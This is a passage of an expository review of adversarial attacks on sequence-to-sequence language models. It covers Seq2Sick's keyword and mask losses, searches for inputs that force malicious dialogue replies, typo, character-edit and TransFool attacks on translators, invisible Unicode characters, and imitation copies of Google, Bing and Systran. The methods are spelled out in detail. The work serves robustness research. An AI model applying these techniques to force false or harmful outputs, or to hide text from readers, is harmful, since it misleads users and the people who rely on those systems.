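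For a keyword $k$, the attacker wants the opposite, a word that leads instead of one that falls behind. The keyword only has to lead somewhere, so the loss takes the minimum over all positions:

$$L=\min_{t}\;\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;\max_{y\neq k}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

If "arrest" scores 4.0 below the top word at the first position, 0.7 below at the second and 2.5 below at the third, the loss is 0.7, and the gradient comes only from the second position. If another position later has the smallest gap, the loss uses that one instead.

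With several keywords, one could add up their losses, but the losses for two keywords may then come from the same position. Suppose "police" scores 6.0 and "arrest" 5.9 at the second position, and every other word scores much less. With a margin of at least 0.1, the loss terms are −0.1 and +0.1. The total of zero suggests that the attack has nearly succeeded, although only one of the words can appear there. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a mask, which sets the term for a position to infinity if a keyword already has the highest score there. The loss for "arrest" must then come from another position, such as the third, where its score is 2.5 below the highest.

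The printed mask blocks the position for every keyword, including the one that holds it. Taken literally, this would hide the success of "police" from the optimizer and make it work towards a second "police" elsewhere. The accompanying text describes a mask for the remaining keywords only. An earlier attack on image captioning has the mask in that form. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, altered photographs so that a model described them wrongly, and four of the five researchers behind Seq2Sick belonged to that team. For keyword number $i$ in a set $K$, their mask is

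$$m_{t,i}(v)=\begin{cases}\text{a very large number} & \text{if a keyword other than } k_i \text{ leads at position } t\\ v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The captioning attack also had to handle a problem that keyword attacks face on any decoder. The scores at each position depend on the words before it, which an attacker who specifies only keywords doesn't know in advance. Chen and colleagues gave the decoder its own caption of the unaltered photograph at first, then replaced it with the model's current caption every five steps. The keywords gradually appeared.

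### Why free optimization fails on text

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of input word $i$ (the vector that represents it inside the model), $\delta_i$ is the change to it, and $W$ is the set of embeddings that belong to real words. The simplest attack treats the vectors like pixels, optimizes $\delta$ without restriction, and then replaces each resulting vector with the nearest embedding in $W$. Cheng and colleagues tried this keyword attack on 100 news sentences, and it failed on all of them.

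Cheng et al. explain that real words are sparse in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, so the nearest word can be far from the optimized vector. Replacing the vector with that word may turn an excellent loss into a poor one.

Distance from real words can't be the only cause. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, found the same failure in a dialogue model, even though their optimizer had already pushed the inputs very close to real words. Replacing each input with the exact word changed it only slightly, but the differences built up as the encoder read the sentence, and the decoder produced a completely different output.

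### The three remedies

Cheng and colleagues changed the problem in three ways. They required every vector to be a real word after each step, they penalized the number of changed words, and they penalized vectors that stray from real words:

$$\text{minimize } L(x+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|_2\quad\text{subject to } x_i+\delta_i\in W$$

After every gradient step, the attack projects each word's vector onto that of the closest real word. The gradients are therefore always computed on an actual sentence, and the attacker learns immediately if a replacement has spoiled the effect. But projection can undo small steps. If a step covers less than half the distance to the nearest other word, the vector returns to the word it came from. If no word in the sentence moves far enough, the next gradient is the same, and with a fixed step size the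 sentence never changes.

The middle term, the group lasso, adds up the lengths of the changes to each word. Attacks on images usually penalize the squared length instead, which favours spreading a change thinly. Under the squared penalty, one change of length 5 has a penalty of 25, while five changes of length 1 have a total penalty of only 5. In text, the second option alters five words instead of one. With plain lengths, both options have a penalty of 5, so spreading the change has no advantage.

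The group lasso also sets small changes to exactly zero. Its shrinkage step compares the length of each word's change with a threshold, which is the step size $\eta$ times $\lambda_1$:

$$\text{shrink}(\delta_i)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \|\delta_i\|\le\eta\lambda_1\\[2pt] \delta_i-\eta\lambda_1\dfrac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, with two-dimensional vectors and a threshold of 1, the change (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it becomes zero and the original word returns. The change (3, 4) has length 5, so the step subtracts (0.6, 0.8), the vector of length 1 in the same direction, and leaves (2.4, 3.2). A squared penalty strong enough to produce the same result for (3, 4) shrinks every change by a fifth, so it would leave the small one at (0.24, 0.32) and never reach zero.

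The last term, which Cheng and colleagues call gradient regularization, measures how far each vector is from the nearest real word. They found that attacks often end up in regions with few or no words, where even the closest word is a poor substitute. The term's role is unclear, because it is zero for every sentence made of real words and so cannot favor one over another. It can only steer the search between projections, and the printed algorithm doesn't show where it enters.

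That algorithm also has two errors that matter to anyone who wants to reproduce the attack. It adds the gradient to $\delta$, which would raise the loss, although the goal is to minimize it. It also sets every change to zero before it compares the length with the threshold, so no change could ever survive. A corrected round runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ for the current sentence, with one backward pass through the model.
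2. Apply the shrinkage step to each word's change.
3. Move against the gradient, by subtracting $\eta\nabla_\delta L$.
4. Replace each vector with the nearest real word, and start the next round from that sentence.

Later attacks with the same structure confirm that the step goes against the gradient. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes a gradient descent step followed by projection, and *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) moves the embedding "in the opposite direction of the gradient" before projection.

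Most of the computing time goes into searching the whole vocabulary for the nearest words. The attack considers all positions at once, whereas most earlier attacks on text classifiers looked for the best single replacement, made it and repeated the search. Seq2Sick is still slow by later standards. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports 38.85 seconds per sentence for Seq2Sick and 1.45 seconds for a simpler attack.

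How much each remedy contributes is unknown. Cheng and colleagues announce experiments to check the importance of all three but report no results. Their only comparison is with the free optimization that failed on 100 sentences, which used none of the three.

TextAttack, a software toolkit of ready-made attacks on text models, includes one named after Seq2Sick. Unlike the original, it greedily swaps words for ones with similar embeddings and uses no gradient descent. Its success rates are therefore not evidence about the method described here.

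### Results

Both models were LSTM encoder-decoder networks with attention, and their inputs and outputs were sequences of whole words. Cheng and colleagues trained the summarizer on 380,000 pairs from Gigaword, a collection of news text, and the translator on 453,000 sentence pairs. They drew the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, after removing words like "a" and "the".

The BLEU scores in the table compare the altered input with the original, so a high score means the attack changed little. The share of changed words is the average number of changes divided by the average input length, which was 30.1 words for Gigaword and 11.5 for translation.

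| Task | Goal | Success | Words changed | Share of the input | BLEU of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (Gigaword) | Different at every position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 7% | 0.828 |
| Summarization (Gigaword) | One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 7% | 0.801 |
| Summarization (Gigaword) | Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 16% | 0.523 |
| Summarization (Gigaword) | Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 29% | 0.413 |
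| Translation | Different at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 | 30% | 0.349 |
| Translation | One keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 16% | 0.705 |
| Translation | Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 35% | 0.303 |
| Translation | Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 46% | 0.205 |

A preprint of *Seq2Sick* reports a BLEU score of 0.323 instead of 0.413 for the three-keyword attack on Gigaword. Results were similar on two other news collections, DUC2003 and DUC2004. The attack changed every position of the summary for 85.2% of sentences in DUC2003 and 84.2% in DUC2004, altering an average of 2.9 and 2.5 words respectively. The attack with one target keyword succeeded on 99.6% of sentences in both collections. With two keywords it succeeded on about 88%, and with three on 38.3% in DUC2003 and 37.4% in DUC2004.

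Attacks with three target keywords succeeded more often in translation than in summarization, although the translator's inputs were much shorter. One possible reason is that the example summaries have only five to nine words, and three unrelated keywords take up much of that. Another is that a translator converts nearly every input word into an output word, so an attacker can get a German keyword into the output by inserting its English equivalent into the input.

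Cheng and colleagues also tried the one-keyword attack on a Transformer. The success rate was 17% lower than on the LSTM models, and the BLEU score of the inputs fell by 0.13. They don't say which task they used or whether they mean 17 percentage points, but the LSTM rate was almost 100%, so the Transformer rate was about 83% either way. They conclude that Transformers are more robust, but this model also took pieces of words as input instead of whole words, so the comparison changed two things at once. A lower success rate for one attack also doesn't show that the model resists attacks in general. *TransFool* (2023) reports that its newer attack succeeds more often than Seq2Sick on Transformer translators and better preserves the input's meaning.

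### How small were the changes?

The abstract of *Seq2Sick* states that changing fewer than three words is enough for high success rates. That is accurate for making a summary differ at every position and for forcing one keyword into the output in either task. But making a translation differ at every position took 3.5 changes on average, or 30% of an 11.5-word sentence. To force three keywords into the output, the attack replaced nearly half the sentence.

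The BLEU scores of the inputs are hard to compare between tasks, because replacing one word lowers the score more in a short sentence. Replacing a word in the middle of an 11-word sentence reduces BLEU from 1 to about 0.70, while the same change in a 30-word sentence reduces it only to about 0.91. The count of changed words ignores sentence length. By either measure, the changes to the translation inputs were large.

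Neither measure shows whether the altered sentence still reads like language. Cheng and colleagues checked this by computing perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model; lower values indicate more natural text.

| Inputs | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102 | 121 |
| Different at every position | 114 | 149 |
| One keyword | 160 | 199 |
| Two keywords | 352 | 385 |

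Cheng et al. take these figures as evidence that the sentences keep their grammatical structure. This is plausible for the non-overlapping attack, where perplexity rose by 12% and 23%. With two keywords it more than tripled, and they give no figure for three. Averages over long sentences can also hide local damage. In one altered input, "jean-sebastien" replaces "ordered", so the Yugoslav president "has jean-sebastien most units of his army back to their barracks".

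### When a different output is correct

Replacing a word in the input can change the correct output. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) notes that evaluations of attacks had largely ignored this, and the published examples from Seq2Sick show how much it matters.

The non-overlapping criterion compares words by position, so an output can pass just because its words have shifted. "Today police arrest two men" differs from "police arrest two men" at every position, though it only adds one word. Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, which is stricter than what they measured. In one of their translation examples, the original output is "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water), and the new output begins "Kinder sind in der Wasser" (children are in the water, with a wrong article). Every position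 differs, but both outputs contain "Wasser" and most of the meaning is the same. The attack had also changed "child" to "children" in the input, so the plural is correct. The translator did make errors, including a placeholder for an unknown word at the end, but they are much less severe than "different at every position" suggests.

A sentence can have several good summaries, and a small change to it may simply move the model from one to another. For example, altering the sentence about the Yugoslav army changed its summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The original sentence supports both, since it also mentions that the president may avoid an attack by the alliance. The alteration removed the verb "ordered", so it was reasonable for the summary to cover the other half.

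Keyword attacks raise the question of whether the attacker has just put the keyword into the input in other words. The three published examples for the target "police arrest" give different answers:

| Replacements in the input | Original summary | New summary |
|---|---|---|
| "korea" → "detectives", "entering" → "apprehended" | "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages" | "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages" |
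| "congolese rebels" → "nordic detectives", "kindu" → an unknown word | Congolese rebels say they have entered an unnamed place | Nordic police arrest a number of people in Congo |
| "nursing a" → "cops cops" | "yeltsin stays home after illness" | "yeltsin stays home after police arrest" |

In the first row, "police" is a fair shortening of "detectives" and "arrest" of "apprehended". The new input is nonsense, and the summary reproduces it accurately. In the other two rows, nothing in the input means "arrest", so the model added it. The last summary is a serious error because it gives readers a false report about a head of state. Cheng and colleagues point out that the inserted words and the keywords tend to occur together in the training data. This explains both the paraphrase and the added arrests, since a summarizer trained on text where "cops" often appears near "arrest" may output both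 when the input contains only one.

Translation has the same problem. For the target "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), the attack changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes", and the output contained both keywords. "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", so only "sitzt" is a mistake. The 100% success rate for one keyword may include many cases in which the model translated the altered input correctly. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the usual way of testing targeted attacks on translators largely overestimates their success.

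To show that the attacks preserved meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 sentences through a commercial sentiment classifier, and the label changed for only 11 of them (2.2%). But sentences with very different content can have the same sentiment. One attack replaced "asia" with "lynn", which changes what the sentence is about but not its tone. Replacing two or three random words in a 35-word news report would probably leave most labels unchanged too, so the 2.2% is weak evidence without that comparison.

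### Output size and robustness

Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, and gave two reasons. The input is discrete, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes. The number of possible outputs is also almost unlimited, compared with perhaps a thousand labels for a classifier, so it is harder to make the model produce one particular sentence.

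The argument from output size does not fit the evidence from other kinds of input. DeepSpeech can also output a practically unlimited number of sentences, but Carlini and Wagner made it produce the exact target in all 1,000 attempts. Qin and colleagues matched that rate on an encoder-decoder recognizer, so the result was not specific to CTC. Chen and colleagues attacked an encoder-decoder image-captioning model with an LSTM decoder, much like the summarizer. Their altered photographs produced the exact target caption in 95.8% of 1,000 cases.

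The number of possible sentences is a poor guide to the attack's difficulty because neither the decoder nor the attacker has to search through them all. The loss for a ten-word target has ten terms. Each term compares the score of one target word with the scores of the alternatives, and its gradient indicates how to change the input to raise that word's relative score. The number of terms grows in proportion to the target's length, although the number of possible sentences grows exponentially.

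The keyword results are the closest comparison between continuous and discrete inputs, since both attacks use nearly the same loss:

| Keywords | Captioning, altered pixels | Summarization on Gigaword, altered words |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Two | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Three | 96.0% | 43.0% |

Adding a second and third keyword barely lowers the attack's success rate when the input is an image, but the rate drops sharply at three keywords when the input is text. This suggests that discrete input is the main obstacle, but the keywords were also chosen differently. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a caption that the model had written for another photograph. Such words, like "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", fit into one sentence, while three random words from a news vocabulary may not. A fair test would attack the summarizer with keywords from one of its own summaries, but neither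 team did this.

Discreteness protects against invisible changes, as Cheng and colleagues say, because a reader who has the original can spot every replaced word. But the attacker still has about $1.6\times10^{14}$ ways to replace three words in an 11-word sentence if the vocabulary has 10,000 words. One of them might produce the target even if the attack fails to find it.

### Hard to search and hard to fool

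The success rates in Seq2Sick do not show whether an attack failed because no input would have worked or because the optimizer missed one that would have. The model is hard to fool only in the first case.

He and Glass found a way to tell them apart on dialogue models, which read one line of a conversation and write a reply. They first collected 500 replies that a model had given to real test inputs. At least one input produces each of these replies, so any failure to find one is due to the search. They also wrote 1,000 malicious replies, such as "i command you", that nobody would want from a technical-support assistant. The attacker could use any input, not just one close to an existing sentence. The table gives the share of replies that the attention model produced word for word with greedy decoding.

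| Method of search | Replies known to be reachable | Malicious replies |
|---|---|---|
| Free optimization of the word vectors | 95% | 7.2% |
| Optimization over mixtures of words, pushed towards single words | 63.4% | 1.7% |
| The same mixtures after replacement with single words | 0% | 0% |
| Search over real words only | 82.8% | 0% |

The attack in the third row failed, although a working input existed for each of the 500 reachable replies. Someone who had tried only that method would have wrongly concluded that the model was perfectly robust. Likewise, the failure of free optimization on Cheng and colleagues' 100 sentences is not evidence that the summarizer is robust.

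The search in the last row tests only real sentences. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist the 100 most promising words, runs the model with each and keeps the best. It sweeps through the sentence up to 50 times from each of ten random starting points, which can take up to 750,000 runs of the model for a 15-word input. Because the search uses the gradient only to choose which words to try, it avoids the accumulated error that ruined the mixtures. On a second model without attention, the search found 65% of the reachable replies.

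Because this search usually finds an input when one exists, its failure on the malicious replies is some evidence, though not proof, that no such inputs exist. Inputs for malicious replies might be harder to find because they are much rarer or stranger than those for ordinary replies. To settle the matter on a small scale, He and Glass built a toy model that reads up to six characters and spells out a word. They report trying every possible input and finding none that produced any of 500 malicious phrases or 18,000 random strings. Six characters from their set of 33 make about 1.3 billion inputs, but their counts of outputs that were not real words imply a total of only about 13 million, so it is unclear how complete the enumeration was.

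These results support Cheng and colleagues' observation that some sentences are practically impossible to obtain, but they suggest a different reason. Even when free optimization removed the restriction to real words, attacks on the dialogue model produced the malicious replies only 7.2% of the time. For replies that the model already tended to write, the rate was 95%, about the same as for captions taken from the captioning model's own output. All these targets belong to an almost unlimited set of sentences, so the size of that set can't explain the difference. He and Glass suspect that the decoder acts like a language model, which gives little probability to word sequences unlike its training data. No attack made any of their models produce a random string of common words, but a model trained on film subtitles, which contain many insults, occasionally produced malicious replies (3% of the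 time without attention and 6.6% with it).

This protection also depends on how the model picks its words. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, but dialogue systems often sample words according to their probabilities. He and Glass therefore looked for inputs that made every word of a malicious reply at least as probable as an average word of a real one. They also required the input to be something a user might plausibly type, as judged by a language model. On the technical-support model with attention, they found such inputs for 10.2% of the malicious replies, even though greedy decoding had produced none of them.

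## Later attacks on translation and the test of preserved meaning

Cheng and colleagues could count an attack on a translation model as a success even when the model translated the altered sentence correctly. To find real faults, later researchers had to measure how much of the source sentence's meaning an attack preserves. They also tried edits that readers can easily ignore or cannot see at all.

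### Comparing the loss in the source with the loss in the translation

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues proposed that an attack should preserve meaning in the source sentence and destroy it in the translation. Let $x$ be the source sentence, $\hat x$ its altered version and $y$ the reference translation. The model translates $x$ as $y_M$ and $\hat x$ as $\hat y_M$. If $s$ measures the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1, the relative loss in the translation is

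$$d=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\right)$$

and the success of the attack is

$$S=s(x,\hat x)+d$$

An attack passes if $S>1$, which is the same as $d>1-s(x,\hat x)$. In other words, the translation must lose more than the source did.

Suppose the original translation scores 0.60 against the reference. One attack produces a source sentence that is 0.85 similar to the original source and lowers the translation's score to 0.45. The relative loss is 0.25, so $S$ is 1.10 and the attack passes. Another attack lowers the score to 0.36, but its source sentence is only 0.55 similar to the original. The relative loss is 0.40, so $S$ is 0.95 and the attack fails, although it damages the translation more.

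The result depends on the similarity score. People are the best judges, but they are slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute. French and English speakers rated 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations on a scale from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, both well formed). The table shows how strongly three automatic scores correlated with these ratings (1 is a perfect correlation).

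| Score | What it compares | French sources | English translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Exact sequences of words | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | Words, including synonyms and other forms of a word | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | Sequences of characters | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, but a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

Two published examples show the test's use and its limits. In the first, misspelling three words in a French sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits reduced the whole translation to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the relative loss 0.84, so $S$ was 1.65. In the second, misspelling two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The source similarity was 0.54 and the relative loss zero, so the attack failed the test, even though the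 model had dropped the month because of a typing error that would not confuse any French reader. The translation's score did not fall, because the reference translation happened to begin with "This is".

### Which replacements pass

Michel and colleagues used the test to compare three white-box attacks on models that translate into English. All three rank possible replacements by a quick estimate. If $w_i$ is the vector of the current word, $\hat w$ that of a candidate and $L$ the loss the attacker wants to raise, the replacement changes the loss by roughly

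$$(\hat w-w_i)^\top\nabla_{w_i}L$$

For example, if the gradient is (2, −1), a replacement that moves the vector by (0.5, −1) should raise the loss by 2, while one that moves it by (1, 2) should leave the loss unchanged. A single gradient computation is therefore enough to rank the whole vocabulary as replacements at every position.

The attacks differed only in which replacements they allowed. These are the averages for a French–English LSTM model that reads whole words, with three replacements per sentence:

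| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative loss in the translation | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| The ten words with the nearest vectors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Across three source languages and four models, only the letter swaps consistently passed the test of preserved meaning on average. Unconstrained replacement damaged the translations most, but it damaged the meaning of the source text about as much.

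Using chrF probably favored the letter swaps, because a word with two swapped letters still shares many character sequences with the original, while a synonym may share none. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this. When they used METEOR for Czech and German, the nearest-word attack preserved more of the source than the letter swaps did. The correlation between chrF and human ratings was also only 0.383 on letter swaps.

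The nearest-word attack lowered the scores of word-based Transformers by 19% to 21%, but those of word-based LSTM models by only 15% to 16%. This is evidence against Cheng and colleagues' earlier conclusion that Transformers are more robust than LSTM models. Letter swaps, however, did slightly less damage to the Transformers.

### Change in output per unit of change in input

The formula of Michel and colleagues needs a reference translation. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, proposed a measure that works without one. It divides the change in the output by the change in the input:

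$$\beta=\frac{D_{out}\big(f(x),f(\hat x)\big)}{D_{in}(x,\hat x)}$$

Here $f$ is the model and each $D$ is a distance between two texts. Henderson and colleagues computed the distances from InferSent, a network that turns a sentence into a vector intended to reflect its meaning. An attacker may change the input by any amount, but the more the input changes, the less a given change in the output counts.

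A ratio has no natural threshold, so they estimated a normal value from pairs of unrelated real sentences. For summaries of news sentences, the ratio averaged 2.17 on these pairs and 134.62 on inputs that Seq2Sick had altered. They take the higher average as a sign that the attack causes mistakes.

That average is fragile because the gain grows without limit as the input distance approaches zero. In one example, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a sentence about a Palestinian government. The InferSent distance between the two inputs was 0.00, although the meaning had changed, and the gain was 4,694. If one sentence in 35 had a gain that high, those sentences alone would account for the whole average.

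A high gain doesn't prove a mistake either. When the attack changed "games" to "periods" in a headline about football scorers, the summary changed from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The gain was 9.5, more than four times the normal value, yet Henderson and colleagues use this case to show that a summary can share no words with the original and still be correct.

Both measures therefore depend on a model or formula that estimates similarity, and both can be wrong about individual sentences. They are more useful for comparing attacks over many sentences, as long as the score is not biased toward one kind of edit.

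### Typing errors

People can usually read a misspelt sentence. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested how well machine translation models translate such text. Their attack makes errors at random, so it needs no search and no access to the model.

They collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and from the writing of language learners, then used them to replace every word that had a recorded mistake. This changed about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and half of those in Czech. They also made artificial errors by swapping two neighbouring letters inside each word of at least four letters, or by replacing one letter in each word with an adjacent key. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German into English.

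| System | What it reads | Clean text | Swapped letters | Adjacent keys | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | Words, built from their characters | 0.348 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.140 |
| char2char | Characters | 0.300 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.127 |
| Nematus | Pieces of words | 0.342 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.107 |

The artificial errors hurt Nematus most because it has learned common pieces of words, and one wrong letter breaks a familiar piece into unfamiliar ones.

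Google Translate also lost more than half its score on text with real mistakes. The score fell from 0.433 to 0.167 for French, from 0.387 to 0.186 for German and from 0.265 to 0.123 for Czech. Google's spell checker recovered part of the loss for French and German but none for Czech.

To check that people could still read such text, Belinkov and Bisk gave a German paragraph with scrambled letters to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble. The machine translators produced nonsense. One reader and one paragraph are little evidence, but earlier reading research cited in the paper supports the same conclusion. Altering even a small share of the German words substantially lowered the scores of char2char and Nematus.

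### Character edits that follow the gradient

In 2017 the Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou report in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that the system had confused two words that differ by one character. They wanted to know how easily an attacker could cause such errors on purpose.

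Their white-box attack can replace, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighbouring ones. Each character enters the model as a vector with a 1 at its own place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing $a$ with $b$ at position $j$ of word $i$ therefore changes the loss $J$ by about

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The estimate is rough but good enough to decide which edits to try first. On German sentences with one character changed in every word, its rank correlation with the true increase in loss was 0.61. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only edits that produced an unknown word, because changing one real word into another, such as "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), can make a different translation correct.

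When the attacker edits every word and only wants a bad translation, gradient-guided edits are hardly more effective than random ones. For French, the model's BLEU score fell from about 0.375 on clean text to 0.047 with gradient-guided character insertions and 0.049 with random ones. For swaps in German, random edits did slightly more damage.

The gradient matters more when the attacker has a specific goal, such as removing one word from the translation without changing the rest. Such an attack could keep a name private or delete a "not". The table covers the attempts that removed the word.

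| Source language | Characters changed, gradient | Characters changed, random |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 |

Replacing a word with another is harder still. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tried to replace the word with the model's second choice. When they tried its hundredth choice, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

These harder attacks also make the source less readable. To turn "therapist" into "psychopath", the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", which a German reader can probably still decipher. But it changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" to turn "competition" into "throwaway", and no reader could decipher that. A similarity score for the whole sentence would barely fall, because every other word is intact. For an attack on a single word, the test of preserved meaning therefore has to be applied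 to that word.

### Fluent replacements

Misspellings are easy to spot, so other attacks try to produce a correct sentence. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, searched for such sentences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which edits damage the translation, and reported that their examples preserve meaning. *TransFool*, by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, uses gradients and minimizes three terms together:

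$$L_{adv}+\alpha L_{sim}+\beta L_{LM}$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the correct translation, which the attacker wants to lower. The second measures how far each new word is from the one it replaces, and the third measures how improbable the sentence is under a language model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 and $\beta$ to 1.8.

Like Seq2Sick, the attack takes a gradient step and then moves every vector to the nearest real token. It differs mainly in how it measures distance. Two words can be close together in a translator's vector space without meaning the same thing, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues measure distance in a language model's vector space instead. They trained an extra layer to convert the translator's vectors into the language model's. In a comparison on one model, this raised the similarity between original and altered sentences from 0.78 to 0.85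 and left the success rate about the same.

They count an attack as successful if the translation's BLEU score falls below half its original value. They tested Transformer models that translate English into French. The last column shows results for attacks fitted to one model, Marian, and tried on another, mBART50.

| Attack | Tokens changed | Similarity of the source | Success on Marian | Success on mBART50 | Fitted to Marian, tried on mBART50 |
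|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 13.9% | 0.85 | 69% | 61% | 70% |
| Nearest words | 19.2% | 0.82 | 37% | 31% | 34% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted to untargeted attacks | 14.0% | 0.75 | 27% | 26% | 26% |

The first three columns of figures are for Marian. In the last column, TransFool also sent the target model about 27 queries per sentence to find out when to stop. A black-box word-replacement attack needed 1,423 queries and succeeded on 56% of sentences.

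Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that TransFool finds weaknesses that many translation models share. Its examples transferred even between target languages, and sentences crafted to fool an English–German model succeeded in 61% of attempts against an English–French one.

Changes in meaning could explain part of this. If an attack changes what the sentence says, any good model will produce a translation that differs from the old reference, and its BLEU score will fall. This would explain why examples fitted to Marian worked about as well against mBART50 as examples fitted to mBART50 itself. By contrast, targeted attacks on speech recognizers, which must make the model output one particular sentence, rarely transfer.

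One published example shows both effects. TransFool changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in the sentence "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". The French translation left out "the most eager" and the enlisting, which is a real failure. But it also had "Québec" where the reference has "Oregon", and even a perfect translation would have lost points for that. The similarity of 0.85 does not rule out such changes, since sentences that differ only in a name are close in topic and grammar. A fairer test would have people translate the altered sentences and score the model against those translations.

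### Characters that readers cannot see

Computers store each character as a numeric code, and characters with different codes can look the same on a screen, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes, also includes characters with no width. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 such characters that an attacker could hide in a sentence. Criminals had already used them inside web links in 2018 to get past Microsoft's filters.

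*Bad Characters* (Boucher et al., 2021) turned this into a general attack on language systems. As *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes it, the attack swaps letters for lookalikes and inserts invisible characters or control codes that delete or reorder the displayed text. The model's vocabulary doesn't contain the altered words, so the model receives an unknown token or the wrong pieces of words. An evolutionary search looks for the edits, up to a fixed number, that most reduce the model's score for the correct answer.

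*Fact-Saboteurs* used the method against a system that checks claims against written evidence. The search often altered names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim.

Invisible characters should affect a translation model much as misspellings do, since both turn a known word into an unknown one. But the displayed sentence can look exactly the same, so the reader loses nothing. This makes invisible characters the closest equivalent in text to an inaudible change in a recording. chrF has another weakness here as a test of the source, because it compares stored characters and would register a loss that no reader could see.

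### Imitations of commercial translators

An attacker cannot get gradients from a commercial translation service. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, got around this by training copies of such services. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection to services from Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations and trained a Transformer on the pairs. They estimate that the data for such a copy can cost as little as 10 dollars.

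| Service | BLEU of the service | BLEU of the imitation | BLEU of the imitation's output against the service's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.320 | 0.315 | 0.656 |
| Bing | 0.329 | 0.324 | 0.677 |
| Systran | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.690 |

The last column matters most to an attacker, who needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. Two Transformers that Wallace and colleagues trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 0.621 against each other. Those models translated from German into English and were tested on a different collection, so the comparison is only approximate.

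An attacker can compute gradients on the imitation and try the resulting attacks on the real service. Wallace and colleagues ranked replacements with the same estimate as Michel and colleagues, but then ran the model on the top 50 candidates at each position and kept the best. They found this step essential because the top-ranked candidate is often not the best one.

They report that all three services were vulnerable to every type of attack they tried. In the clearest example, they changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F", and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, or about 72°F. The edit raised the source temperature by only two degrees, but the translation described mild weather instead of dangerous heat, so it lost more of the original meaning than the edited source did.

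Other attacks used meaningless text. Google translated one string of broken words as "I will bomb the country". The test of preserved meaning doesn't apply here, because the source had no meaning to preserve, but the output could still embarrass the company or get a user into trouble. Wallace and colleagues also found a meaningless phrase that Bing left out of its German translation, along with everything after it. In one case the lost text was "the secret code is HX532", and a reader of the German would not know that anything was missing.

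These examples worked in April 2020. They show that a copy can be close enough to the original for attacks to transfer, but because they were chosen, they can't show how often that happens.

### Noisy text and large language models

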